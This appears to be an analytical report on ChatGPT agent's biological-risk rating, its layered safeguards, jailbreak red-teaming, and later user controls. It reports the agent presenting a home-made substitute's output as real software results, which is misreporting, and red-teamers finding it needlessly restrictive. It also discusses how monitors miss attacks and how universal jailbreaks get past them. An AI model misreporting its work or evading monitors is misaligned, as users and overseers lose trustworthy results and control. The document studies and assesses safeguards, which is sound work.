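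OpenAI rated the agent below High in the other two categories. In cybersecurity, it performed about as well as o3 on more than 100 hacking challenges. It did slightly better on university-level challenges and slightly worse on easier and harder ones. In two simulated networks, none of the models could complete an attack unaided or with hints, but all could when OpenAI supplied part of the solution. The agent showed no improvement over earlier models on software engineering and AI research tasks.

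So OpenAI treated results that were about the same as o3's differently in different categories. This is consistent with its reasoning, because a small gain matters only if the previous model was already close to the threshold. A model that can't break into a practice network even with hints is presumably not close to the cybersecurity threshold.

OpenAI's reasons for the designation all come from tests before release, not from people's use of Operator or deep research. For biology, OpenAI had in effect accepted that learning from release was not enough. In the introduction to the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) credited "practical experience with iterative deployment" with improving its safety procedures. In a footnote to the second version, OpenAI notes that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe harm may require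 significant safeguards against events "that have never been realized".

### What the tests showed

Most of the capability tests used a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals, because refusals would have hidden what the agent could do. OpenAI's outside partners included SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The main results were mixed.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
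| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | No higher than earlier models | Average human baseline 40%, which even GPT-4o exceeded |
| Laboratory protocols, 108 questions | Highest of the models tested | Experts' median 42%, consensus 54%; no model reached either |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Above 63%, but not above 80% | 80th-percentile PhD expert 63%; expert consensus 80% |
| SecureBio's literature-heavy questions, 10 questions | 4 correct | o3: 1.5 on average |
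| Ratings by seven experts | About 7.7 out of 10 for success on tasks | No comparable score published |

The agent performed somewhere between a competent scientist and a panel of experts, depending on the test. It clearly outperformed o3 only on the ten literature-heavy questions. Eight SecureBio staff who tried the agent also found it roughly equal to o3 on most tasks but better on those that involved finding and combining many sources. They thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

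The test had only ten questions, so an agent no better than o3, with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, would still get four or more right about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so o3 was bound to score low. An equally capable model with different strengths would tend to do somewhat better.

The selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though. SecureBio chose 15 hard virology questions in a similar way, and the agent failed on those just as o3 had. The agent seems to have improved specifically at literature research, as one would expect of a product that incorporates deep research.

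The 7.7 is also hard to interpret because it doesn't show how much the agent adds. The seven experts each spent three to five hours with the agent and rated how well it did on tasks they had chosen, but OpenAI published no equivalent rating for o3 or for a search engine. Their comments are more informative. The experts judged its answers to be close to a specialist's, but found it weaker when it had to carry out a task itself, partly because of technical faults.

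They also thought the agent would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. A less experienced person would still need practical skills and the judgment to recognise wrong answers, and the agent's errors could set back someone with moderate experience by months. The experts thought the real danger was a resourceful, persistent novice. These views do not amount to a judgment that the agent met the High threshold, which concerns people with only basic training.

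In a separate exercise, specialists from the company Signature Science looked for signs of Critical capability by asking a version of the agent without safeguards to help with new kinds of threat. The agent could summarise the published literature effectively, but they found no significant gain over existing resources in designing something new, and they rated none of the sessions Critical.

No test directly measured whether ChatGPT agent met the High threshold. Such a test would have to check whether novices using the model without safeguards could create a dangerous biological agent when similar people using the tools of 2021 could not, and nobody could responsibly run that study to the end. OpenAI did run a controlled experiment with novices, but it gave them the model with safeguards, so the experiment tested the safeguards rather than the model's underlying ability.

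### Why browsing makes the scores hard to read

A capability test normally assumes that the model has to work out the answer, but an agent with a web browser may find it online, a problem OpenAI calls contamination. If a question describes a failed laboratory procedure and asks how to fix it, one model might work out what went wrong while another finds the question and its answer online. Both get full marks, but the second would be no help with a procedure that nobody had written about.

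Contamination changed how o3 compared with experts on the protocol questions. In an earlier system card, OpenAI had reported that a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing scored 43%, one point above the median expert. After further work to remove contamination, o3's score fell even though the model had not changed, and every model in the July comparison scored below the median expert.

One solution is to switch browsing off, as OpenAI did when it compared the models on hacking challenges, many of which have published solutions. In biology, that would remove the ability that set ChatGPT agent apart, so SecureBio instead tested the ability to look things up, using questions that depended on a particular publication or on facts from several papers.

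But a good benchmark score doesn't show how much the agent helps a novice. People could already search the scientific literature in 2021, though more slowly and with less idea of what to look for. The agent's contribution is the difference between what it finds and what a determined person would have found without it.

The tacit-knowledge test is the least exposed to contamination. OpenAI wrote it with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published it, so there is no answer key online. Models still did somewhat better with browsing, which suggests part of the gain comes from useful research rather than copied answers.

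Other problems may have made the agent look weaker than it was. SecureBio tested it through the ordinary chat interface. During two of the tests, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. In another task, the agent failed to run a piece of biology software, wrote its own substitute, and presented the substitute's output as the real tool's.

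OpenAI regards all its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts or more time might reveal more capability. It also warns that its confidence intervals can be too narrow when a test has few questions. Because the scores could be wrong in either direction, they could support a decision to treat the agent as High capability or a decision not to.

### Precaution, late recognition or a low-cost label?

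OpenAI calls its decision precautionary, and the framework's procedure supports that description. The advisory group could have cited the agent's similarity to o3, the expert baselines it failed to reach and the seven experts' doubts about novices to conclude that it had not crossed the threshold. Instead, the group recommended treating the agent as High without finding that it had crossed the threshold. According to Nolan, Barak said that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

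Two later cases in cybersecurity show why a developer might act before the evidence is complete. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and was pausing any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. By contrast, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

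Even so, OpenAI seems to have recognized the biological risk somewhat late. In January it rated Operator "low" for biological and similar threats, a level it defined as no more useful than textbooks and search engines. Yet according to the July card, GPT-4o, which powered that first Operator, already scored above the human baseline on virology troubleshooting. The January rating was therefore too low, unless the test is a poor measure of danger.

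The case that OpenAI acted late is stronger for o3. In mid-April OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology. In July Barak said that the idea that models only repeat what a search would find "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today". The change he describes must have happened by mid-2025, when o3 was OpenAI's leading reasoning model. On tasks that needed little research, SecureBio found no real difference between o3 and the agent.

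OpenAI could reply that the agent's research ability decided the classification, and SecureBio's findings partly support that. The agent was better at research than o3, but it wasn't the first OpenAI model that could do it. With browsing, o3 scored above 20% at every stage on OpenAI's long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, as did the agent.

When models improve in small steps, the last one before a High designation will look like a missed case. OpenAI had also been working on biological safeguards for more than a year and had issued its warning in June, so it knew of the problem before launch. The evidence suggests that OpenAI delayed the designation by perhaps a few months, rather than refusing to look for the risk.

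A more cynical reading is that OpenAI gave up little by applying the label. Most people wanted ChatGPT agent for shopping, travel and reports, and few would miss detailed help with virology. Much of the work on safeguards was already done. OpenAI announced the designation and the finding that its safeguards were sufficient on the same day as the product, so the public saw no delay.

Treating the agent as High capability in cybersecurity would probably have burdened OpenAI more than the biology label did. OpenAI would have needed to protect against malicious users and against the model itself acting contrary to the company's wishes during large-scale internal use, and strict limits on hacking could have interfered with ordinary programming. This gave OpenAI a reason to prefer the biology label, but the agent's failures in the simulated networks are enough to explain why it didn't apply the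 cybersecurity label.

The High biology label also had drawbacks for OpenAI. The company accepted that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate questions, which matters to scientists who pay for the product. It also accepted bad publicity. Fortune's headline the day after the launch was about bioweapons rather than the agent's everyday uses. Publishing the label gave outsiders a standard to apply to OpenAI's later models.

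Transformer credits OpenAI for the precautions but objects that the public is "relying on the good graces of AI companies" to take them. The July decision illustrates the problem, even though it was cautious. OpenAI wrote the definition of High, chose the advisory group and made the final decision. SecureBio and the other outside experts supplied evidence but had no vote. The scores were ambiguous enough that a less careful company could have called the same agent safe enough without the precautions.

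## How strong were the biological safeguards?

OpenAI had rated Operator "low" for biological threats, so little depended on whether its safeguards would stop someone asking about weapons. That changed when OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High capability. AI Lab Watch says the company's safeguards were then "load-bearing" for the first time, because OpenAI was relying on them to call a product safe, where it had previously relied on the model's lack of dangerous abilities.

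### From refusals to trusted access

OpenAI designed the safeguards around a threat model, a description of who might misuse the agent and how. The threat model focused mainly on novices trying to create a known biological threat, but also covered experts. OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity specialists to map the steps an attacker would have to complete and identify those where AI would help most. It concluded that an attacker would need to question the agent for weeks or months, so a single leaked answer would do much less harm than a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that makes a model answer many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI put most of its effort into preventing universal jailbreaks.

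OpenAI also sorted biological content into three levels. The most dangerous is direct help with weapons, which hardly anyone needs for a legitimate purpose. Next is detailed "dual-use" help, which might be useful to both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. The lowest level is general scientific explanation. Teran of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, compares the levels to red, yellow and green traffic lights in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*.

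If a user asks the agent for practical help with a dangerous virus, the first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to answer dual-use questions only in general terms.

If the model answers anyway, two automated checks remain. A fast classifier determines whether the content concerns biology. If it does, the classifier passes it to a reasoning monitor, a slower model that determines the content's level and whether the user may see it. The checks cover all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer.

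In the fourth layer, OpenAI scans conversations for signs that a user is trying to create a biological threat, and reviewers with relevant expertise can ban the account. The company also tries to recognise banned users who return under another account, and may report extreme cases to the police.

The fifth layer is for attacks that get past the others. OpenAI looks for jailbreaks in its own traffic and on social media, and runs a bug bounty that pays selected researchers to find them. A repair team then reproduces each jailbreak, patches the system and, if necessary, has the model retrained.

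The last layer, trusted access, would give vetted scientists detailed answers to dual-use questions while still banning help with weapons. This makes strict rules for everyone else easier to justify, but the programme did not exist when ChatGPT agent launched. OpenAI was still building it in August 2025, according to its system card for GPT-5, so vaccine researchers using ChatGPT agent faced the same restrictions as everyone else for at least the first few weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the programme was running by July 2026 as Trusted Access for Biology Research.

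### What would get past every layer?

OpenAI tested the model's training and the two automated checks separately. Recall is the share of relevant content that a check catches. Precision is the share of flagged content that is relevant.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Prompts from red teamers with relevant PhDs | 0.879 safe responses |
| Refusal training | Adversarial prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 safe responses |
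| Biology classifier | Sample resembling ordinary traffic | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Past jailbreaks and borderline cases | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

The refusal training improved on that of earlier models. On the same two sets of prompts, o3 scored 0.829 and 0.899, according to the GPT-5 card. A safe response could be a refusal or an answer too general for practical use.

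The classifier's modest precision matters little, because a false alarm only sends harmless content to the monitor. A false alarm from the monitor, however, blocks a legitimate answer. In testing, about 35 of every 100 items the monitor flagged were acceptable. OpenAI chose this trade-off to catch as much dangerous content as possible. Its red teamers also reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed needlessly restrictive.

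OpenAI published no score for all the layers together, but the separate figures allow a rough calculation. On the hardest prompts, the model gives an unsafe response 12.1% of the time. The automated checks stop that response only if the classifier flags it as biology and the monitor then flags it as dangerous. Both happen about 80.4% of the time (0.960 × 0.838), so the checks miss the other 19.6%. If failures at the different layers were independent, about 2.4% of the hardest prompts (0.121 × 0.196) would produce an unsafe response that no layer stopped. For the prompts that resemble real traffic, the figure would be about 0.6%.

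Independence here means that a prompt that gets past the model is no more likely than any other to get past the checks. This is doubtful because OpenAI used the same three-level scheme to train the model and to guide the monitor, so a dangerous topic assigned to the wrong level could get past both. A disguise that gets a request past one language model may also work on another. About 6% of the hardest prompts would get through if the checks caught only half of the model's unsafe responses, and 12.1% would if the checks caught none.

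OpenAI's later figures suggest that such overlaps are real. In July 2026 it reported that its monitoring caught 87.7% of dangerous biology prompts, 89.7% of dangerous generated text, and 94.8% overall. If "overall" means that catching either one was enough, independent failures would have produced about 98.7%, with roughly a quarter as many misses. Both checks were part of the same monitoring system, so their failures probably overlap more than those of the model and the monitor do. By then OpenAI was training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".

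The 2.4% also combines results from different test sets, and the true figure could be higher or lower. The classifier's recall of 0.960 was measured on a sample of ordinary traffic with machine-made labels, where few people were trying to hide the subject. Its recall on the hardest prompts is probably lower, because an attacker would try to hide it. The monitor's score may be too low, because OpenAI filled its test with jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version and with cases close to the line between two levels.

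Even an accurate figure would apply only to a single prompt, and an attacker can try again. At 2.4%, someone would need about 42 attempts on average for each success, and more than 400 to get ten dangerous answers. Most of the failed attempts would look suspicious, so account bans would provide much of the protection. But once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, success with one question makes success with the next likely, and OpenAI has few failed attempts to notice. The strength of the whole system therefore depends largely on how hard a universal jailbreak is to find.

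### Attacks by specialists

OpenAI had 16 specialists, each with a PhD relevant to biosafety, attack a version of the agent before launch. They made 179 submissions, 110 that they considered unsafe and 69 that they thought OpenAI should look at. Sixteen of the 179, or about 9%, exceeded OpenAI's threshold for biological risk. OpenAI says that it either fixed these cases or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many it fixed, so readers can't tell how many of the 16 were failures of the safeguards and how many may only have been scored too strictly.

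The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and repair. Testing began on o3 with an earlier set of safeguards, but all seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched them all. In 40 hours, FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found three partial weaknesses that let attacks past some layers of the safeguards but not all.

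FAR.AI concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could be a single point of failure.

AI Lab Watch points out that these counts are hard to interpret. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the testers found, so it is unclear how hard it would be to find more. The seven patched attacks could be nearly all there were or a small fraction. It would be more useful to measure how much work it takes to find another attack after the fixes.

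OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published two months after the launch, contains some evidence of that kind. Towards the end of the testing, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many warnings. UK AISI could continue because OpenAI had switched off account bans for its testers. OpenAI had also let them read the monitor's reasoning and the company's internal policy. An ordinary attacker would have had none of these advantages and would probably have been banned before finishing the attack. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

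The collaboration ran from May until the release of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the faults were errors in the product's configuration, not in a model's judgment, and let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. The 2.4% calculation leaves out such faults because it assumes that every check runs. Testers could find them only by attacking the finished product, so this part of the work was probably more useful than another set of test prompts.

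OpenAI reused the July classifier and monitor for GPT-5 in August without testing them again, so attempts to jailbreak GPT-5 provide further evidence about the July safeguards. Nineteen biologists reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours. OpenAI judged that three contained specific, practically useful information, and said the monitor would have blocked those. FAR.AI spent another 80 hours and found a possible way past the monitoring, but using it badly degraded the answers. UK AISI found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of the safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the GPT-5 system card.

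A skilled team with inside information could still break the system a month after ChatGPT agent launched. OpenAI had acknowledged in July that people might discover unknown universal jailbreaks after release. It argued that these would be hard to find, that bans would discourage people from looking, and that it could fix any that became public. This argument is reasonable for amateurs but weaker for someone who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret.

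By July 2026 OpenAI thought that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and said it aimed to make them hard to find. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. Those attacks concerned cybersecurity, where OpenAI's monitoring had lower recall than in biology (80.6% compared with 94.8%).

### Could the agent help a novice?

The specialists could show where the safeguards failed, but the High threshold concerns people with far less training. OpenAI therefore ran a separate study through a vendor, which recruited contractors with backgrounds in science and technology but not biology. An earlier round with experienced red teamers had tested the method.

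Participants spent at least a day getting to know ChatGPT agent and then took two one-hour quizzes about creating known biological threats. They took one quiz with search engines and other resources but no language model, and the other using the agent with its safeguards on. Each quiz required 10 to 15 long answers, which graders marked for how specific and complete they were.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference |
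|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| B | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it set at a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The published margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 23 points on quiz A and 27 on quiz B, so an effect of 0.6 would be a gain of about 14 points on quiz A and 16 on quiz B. The observed effects were about 0.26 on quiz A and −0.03 on quiz B.

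OpenAI then tested whether the effect was greater than 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 on quiz A and 0.99 on quiz B. Neither result is significant, which alone does not show that the effect is small. But p-values this high are evidence that the effect is below 0.6. If the true effect were 0.6, a result as low as the one on quiz A would occur only about 5% of the time, and one as low as that on quiz B about 1% of the time. The study therefore gives good grounds for ruling out a large effect, though only just on quiz A.

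The study can't rule out a smaller improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15 on quiz A, and from a loss of 13 to a gain of 11 on quiz B. A real improvement of ten points would be consistent with both. OpenAI would have needed more than 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.26. With the groups it had, the chance was only about 20%.

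A gain of six points may not matter much for a typical participant, but OpenAI published only the averages, and a few people could have gained a great deal more. On quiz A, scores varied about twice as widely with the agent as without it, possibly because some participants got much more out of it than others. Quiz B shows no such pattern, so this may be chance. Still, OpenAI's own experts had warned about resourceful, persistent novices, who would be at the top of the distribution.

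Participants also had only an hour per quiz, whereas OpenAI expected a real attacker to need weeks or months. A one-hour quiz can't show that people are unlikely to assemble dangerous information gradually over many sessions, yet OpenAI cited the study as evidence of this. It repeated the argument for GPT-5 without reporting a new study.

The results also don't show why the agent helped so little. The safeguards may have withheld the useful answers, or the agent may have added little to what participants could find in an hour with a search engine. Testing a third group that used the agent without safeguards would have distinguished between these explanations, but at an obvious risk.

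The finding doesn't carry over to later models, because the same safeguards have more to block if the underlying model knows more. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes that model as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks, in tests with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off.

### A prize without a published winner

The bug bounty was OpenAI's most direct test of whether the safeguards held after launch. *Agent bio bug bounty* (OpenAI, 2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made ChatGPT agent answer all ten of the bounty's forbidden questions from a fresh chat. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. Testing began on 29 July, twelve days after the product's release. Researchers had to apply or be invited, and a non-disclosure agreement covered everything they found.

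OpenAI has announced successor programmes but no results. It offered the same prizes in a bounty for GPT-5 and added the condition that the winning prompt must not trigger moderation. The system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, again explained how the bounty worked without giving an outcome. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned it into a permanent private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000. None of these announcements mentions whether anyone had won, how many people had taken part or how long they had tried.

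OpenAI's silence about the results is weak evidence of whether anyone succeeded. If nobody had cleared the ten questions, OpenAI would have had good news to report, but companies often keep the results of security programmes private. The larger reward is equally ambiguous. OpenAI could have published the number of participants and winners without describing any jailbreaks, and outsiders would have learned more from that than from the size of the prize.

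There is also little public evidence on how quickly OpenAI fixes flaws. The best example concerns ordinary security. After the launch, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. That is fast, but retraining a model or a monitor to recognise a new kind of biological jailbreak may take longer.

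### Were the safeguards enough?

Teran calls OpenAI's approach "industry-leading" but mainly praises the process, such as taking precautions before the evidence was definitive, publishing a detailed system card and bringing in outside testers. Teran leaves open how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI will vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it can detect and stop an attacker.

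AI Lab Watch disagrees less than its tone suggests. It considers OpenAI's work about as good as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than every other AI company's. It also accepts that the tests show the model's training and the monitor are "moderately robust". But its doubts are about whether OpenAI meets its own standard, which is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

It considers the shakiest assumption to be that users won't be able to jailbreak the system persistently. UK AISI's results partly support this doubt because they show that a universal attack was possible, but they also support OpenAI's position because attacks had become difficult and conspicuous.

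AI Lab Watch also expects banned users to open other accounts. OpenAI tested its bans by sending two days of red-team traffic through the review process. Every active red teamer was queued for human review, and staff banned them all. This shows that reviewers can catch people who attack the agent intensively for two days, but the test didn't cover someone who spreads the same questions over ten accounts and several months, which is the slow pattern OpenAI expects in its own threat model. OpenAI says it has measures against repeat offenders but has published no test of them.

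The AI Agent Index lists no known incidents for ChatGPT agent. That is reassuring about obvious misuse, but it is little evidence about whether rare, secret misuse has occurred, since the effects might not be visible for months.

Securing the model's weights is a harder problem, because all the other safeguards depend on it. The classifier, the monitor and the account bans run on OpenAI's servers, so a thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without them. The thief could also train away the model's refusals, a step the helpful-only version would not need. Few novices could steal either version, but a government or a criminal group might, and could then pass it on to anyone.

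OpenAI's July system card has a short section on the security controls that a High model needs, which lists access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and dedicated security teams. AI Lab Watch calls this section "one vacuous paragraph" and objects that OpenAI never stated whether it had met its own High standard for security. It adds that outsiders could hardly have checked such a claim anyway.

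OpenAI has good reason not to publish a plan of its defences, but stating plainly that it met the standard, and asking an independent auditor to confirm this, would not have helped a thief. Jailbreaks are also sensitive, and OpenAI published detailed counts of them while leaving out the methods. The security section reappeared almost unchanged in the system cards for GPT-5 and, a year later, GPT-5.6.

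More specific measures came in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI encrypted the model's saved copies, tightened control over who can use them and isolated internal work more strictly. OpenAI introduced these measures after the break-in at Hugging Face and after finding that Astra might reach Critical capability in cybersecurity, so concern about biology doesn't seem to have prompted them.

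AI Lab Watch thinks that theft of model weights is a greater danger than misuse of a product on OpenAI's servers, and that such misuse is relatively easy to prevent. If it is right, OpenAI published more evidence about misuse, the smaller danger, than about weight theft.

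## How did the user controls change after the launches?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with three restrictions that it said it might revisit: watch mode, limits on the terminal's network access, and disabled memory. By December 2026, OpenAI's newer agents could keep working in a user's accounts after the user left, run code with open internet access, and draw on shared memories. These changes came with new products, and OpenAI never announced the end of any of the three restrictions in its release notes.

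### What became of the three restrictions

OpenAI seems to have kept watch mode until ChatGPT agent was discontinued. It still lists the mode as a safeguard on the agent's help page, below a notice that the product is no longer available. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide to the remote browser that ChatGPT Work uses, does not mention watch mode. According to that guide, a task can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, and pauses when ChatGPT needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

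The apparent removal of watch mode matters because the cloud browser has been able to work on some sites that require a login since 25 August 2026. In 2025, an agent in a user's bank account had to stop when the user left. OpenAI may still require the user's attention on certain sites without documenting it, so whether watch mode is completely gone can't be determined from public information.

Software now does some of the monitoring that users did themselves. When OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it added monitoring for cases where an agent may have misinterpreted its instructions. The monitor can pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review it. Boredom doesn't interrupt this monitoring as it can a person's, but the monitor can't determine which of two similar email labels the user meant.

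The terminal's network limits are easier to trace because outsiders tested the later products. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent's terminal could fetch only images and certain datasets. Six months later, Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that code running in ordinary ChatGPT still could not make general requests to the internet. It could install software packages through channels OpenAI controlled, and a separate tool could download files from selected public addresses.

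ChatGPT Work was much more open by default, as Willison's August test suggested. *ChatGPT Work*, a help page from Chico State, a public university in California, lists "internet-enabled code execution" among the product's basic capabilities. The university forbids using Work with "Level 1 or Level 2 data", its labels for confidential and internal information.

OpenAI's launch note for Work mentions research, connected apps and finished documents, but not the open network connection. According to The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), the documentation was so sparse that Willison asked the agent to list its 223 tools. It is therefore unclear when OpenAI decided the old limits were unnecessary, or whether ChatGPT agent kept them until it closed.

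OpenAI showed an early sign of a different approach to memory on 14 August 2026, when it noted that Work was unavailable in projects with "project-only memory". This setting keeps a project's conversations separate from the rest of the user's history, so users who want that separation can't use Work in that project.

The reversal is clearest in dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI introduced in September. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article on a security news site, reports that a dot and ChatGPT share memories. Turning off memory in ChatGPT stops the sharing, but the dot keeps what it already has. Users can't view, edit or delete individual dot memories, though they can read and correct a summary of what ordinary ChatGPT remembers. They therefore have less control over the memory of a dot, which can act on websites, than over that of a chatbot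 that mostly answers questions.

### Atlas and its logged-out mode

Between ChatGPT agent and ChatGPT Work came OpenAI's browser Atlas, whose logged-out mode let the agent work without access to the user's accounts.

Unlike watch mode, this protects people even when they aren't paying attention. An agent that can't open the inbox can't delete the wrong emails. But it also can't help with tasks that require access to the user's accounts. It can compare flights, for example, but can't look up a booking in the user's airline account.

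OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, ten months after its launch, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. In the release notes, OpenAI said it was "building on what we learned from Atlas" and listed multiple tabs, downloads, better navigation and support for logins as improvements.

These lessons are about what makes a good browser. OpenAI could have learned about safety too, because Atlas let people run the same agent with or without access to their accounts. The comparison would have been imperfect, since people presumably chose logged-out mode for different tasks. Still, the share of tasks people ran logged out would have shown whether they used the protection at all, and the closing note doesn't include it.

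A browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app and an extension for Google Chrome replaced Atlas. The built-in browser has its own cookies and logins, while the extension gives ChatGPT access to the user's existing tabs and signed-in sessions. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the extension for tasks that need those sessions and does not mention a logged-out mode. A user can get much the same effect by choosing the built-in browser and never signing in, but Atlas users could export their cookies and passwords to the desktop app, which would carry over their logins.

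### Seven weeks on public pages

ChatGPT Work launched on the day OpenAI announced the end of Atlas. Its cloud browser started with tighter rules than Operator had at launch. The July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* limited the browser to public pages. It did not accept passwords, use password managers, sign in to websites or complete payments, and the task stopped if a site required any of these steps. The browser could save cookies but could not use them to access the user's accounts.

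The cloud browser could already work in the background, so it made sense to keep it out of accounts where an unnoticed mistake would be harmful. In the desktop app, ChatGPT could work on signed-in sites from the start, and the user could follow along on the same page. Whether or not OpenAI intended it, this preserved the principle behind watch mode, because the agent could use accounts only where a user could easily watch. The reason may also have been technical, since many websites block logins from automated browsers.

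The "public pages only" restriction was less protective than it sounds, because ChatGPT could still read private email and type into third-party websites without signing in to them. OpenAI's sample tasks included tracking a package using information from a connected email account and requesting quotes through businesses' public forms.

At launch, ChatGPT agent's connectors to other apps could only read data. By June 2026, users could have ChatGPT draft an email and then send it through Gmail or Outlook from the same conversation. Later that month, OpenAI let users choose whether ChatGPT should always ask before using an app, ask before making changes, or ask only before important changes.

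The new rules made things worse for people who had relied on ChatGPT agent. In the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user reported that Work could open LinkedIn but had to stop at the login page. The user asked OpenAI to restore the old agent or give Work its takeover and login features.

Another user had used the agent to test a website with the username and password of a test account, so a leaked password would have done little harm. Work refused to test the site, even after the user logged in by hand. Its explanation was that it had to stop controlling a page once the page was signed in. Models are often wrong about their own limits, but this explanation fits OpenAI's July rules.

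Users also complained about how OpenAI had handled the change. One asked why the company didn't simply tell people that it was moving them from the agent to Work, when the old product would end, and how to switch. Another said support staff kept asking for troubleshooting steps that the user had already tried.

OpenAI restored logins and takeover on 25 August, 47 days after Work's launch. According to the July guide, the limits applied "at launch", which suggests that OpenAI already planned to relax them. The complaints may have contributed, but OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention them.

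### How the cloud browser signs in

Signing in now takes more steps than it did with takeover mode. ChatGPT pauses when the cloud browser reaches a supported login page, and a separate review model checks the request and the password's destination for signs of phishing. The user then sees the site's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page before typing anything. The password goes straight to the cloud browser, and ChatGPT neither sees nor stores it.

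The review model and the preview improve on the old takeover in one respect, by giving two chances to notice a fake login page. Hiding the password from the agent doesn't help if the agent has opened such a page, because the user will then type the password into the attacker's form. OpenAI hasn't said in its guide how often the model catches a fake page or objects to a real one.

After the login, the session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's cookies. ChatGPT agent also kept cookies, but watch mode used to limit what the agent could do with an open session on a sensitive site while the user was away.

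Tasks can now also start without the user present. ChatGPT agent could already repeat a task every day, week or month. On the day it introduced logins, OpenAI also let Plus and Pro users create tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives or someone posts in a Slack channel, so an outsider can start a task by sending an email. The user chooses the task in advance, and the agent waits for approval before any action that requires it, but it reads the outsider's message while nobody is present.

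The August rules also give users a choice about which websites the cloud browser may open:

- "Always ask", the default, requires permission for each new site.
- "Auto approve" has ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it seems unsafe.
- "Always allow" opens every site, and OpenAI recommends against it.

Users can also allow or block particular sites, which overrides the general setting. None of these choices removes the separate confirmation before a booking or payment.

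On paper, the default is stricter than in 2025, when OpenAI blocked certain sites but its guide to ChatGPT agent described no permission prompt for the rest. It could also produce many prompts. Someone who asks for a comparison of ten hotels might have to approve ten websites, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests that many people will switch to automatic approval or stop reading the prompts. The user also has to decide before ChatGPT has opened the page. The address may reveal an obvious fake, but not a malicious comment on a reputable restaurant site.

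Voorhees tried the new browser the day after its release and could not get it to work at all in Safari on a Mac (*Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, 2026). Some websites refused the login. On others, ChatGPT asked him to take over, but the screen was frozen or no login panel appeared.

He had more success on an iPhone. On a site with a simple login, he typed his password into the form and the agent answered his questions about the site's data. On Apple's affiliate-link dashboard, he had to take over and needed several attempts to solve a CAPTCHA. The agent then collected and analysed the data he wanted. He concluded that the idea was better than its implementation.

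One reviewer's first-day experience may reflect early bugs more than the design. But a frozen takeover screen is a safety problem as well as an annoyance, because takeover also lets a user correct an agent that has gone wrong partway through a task. Voorhees also found that after signing in on his iPhone, he could use the same sessions from his Mac. This is convenient, but it means an intruder in someone's ChatGPT account could probably use every website where the cloud browser is still signed in.

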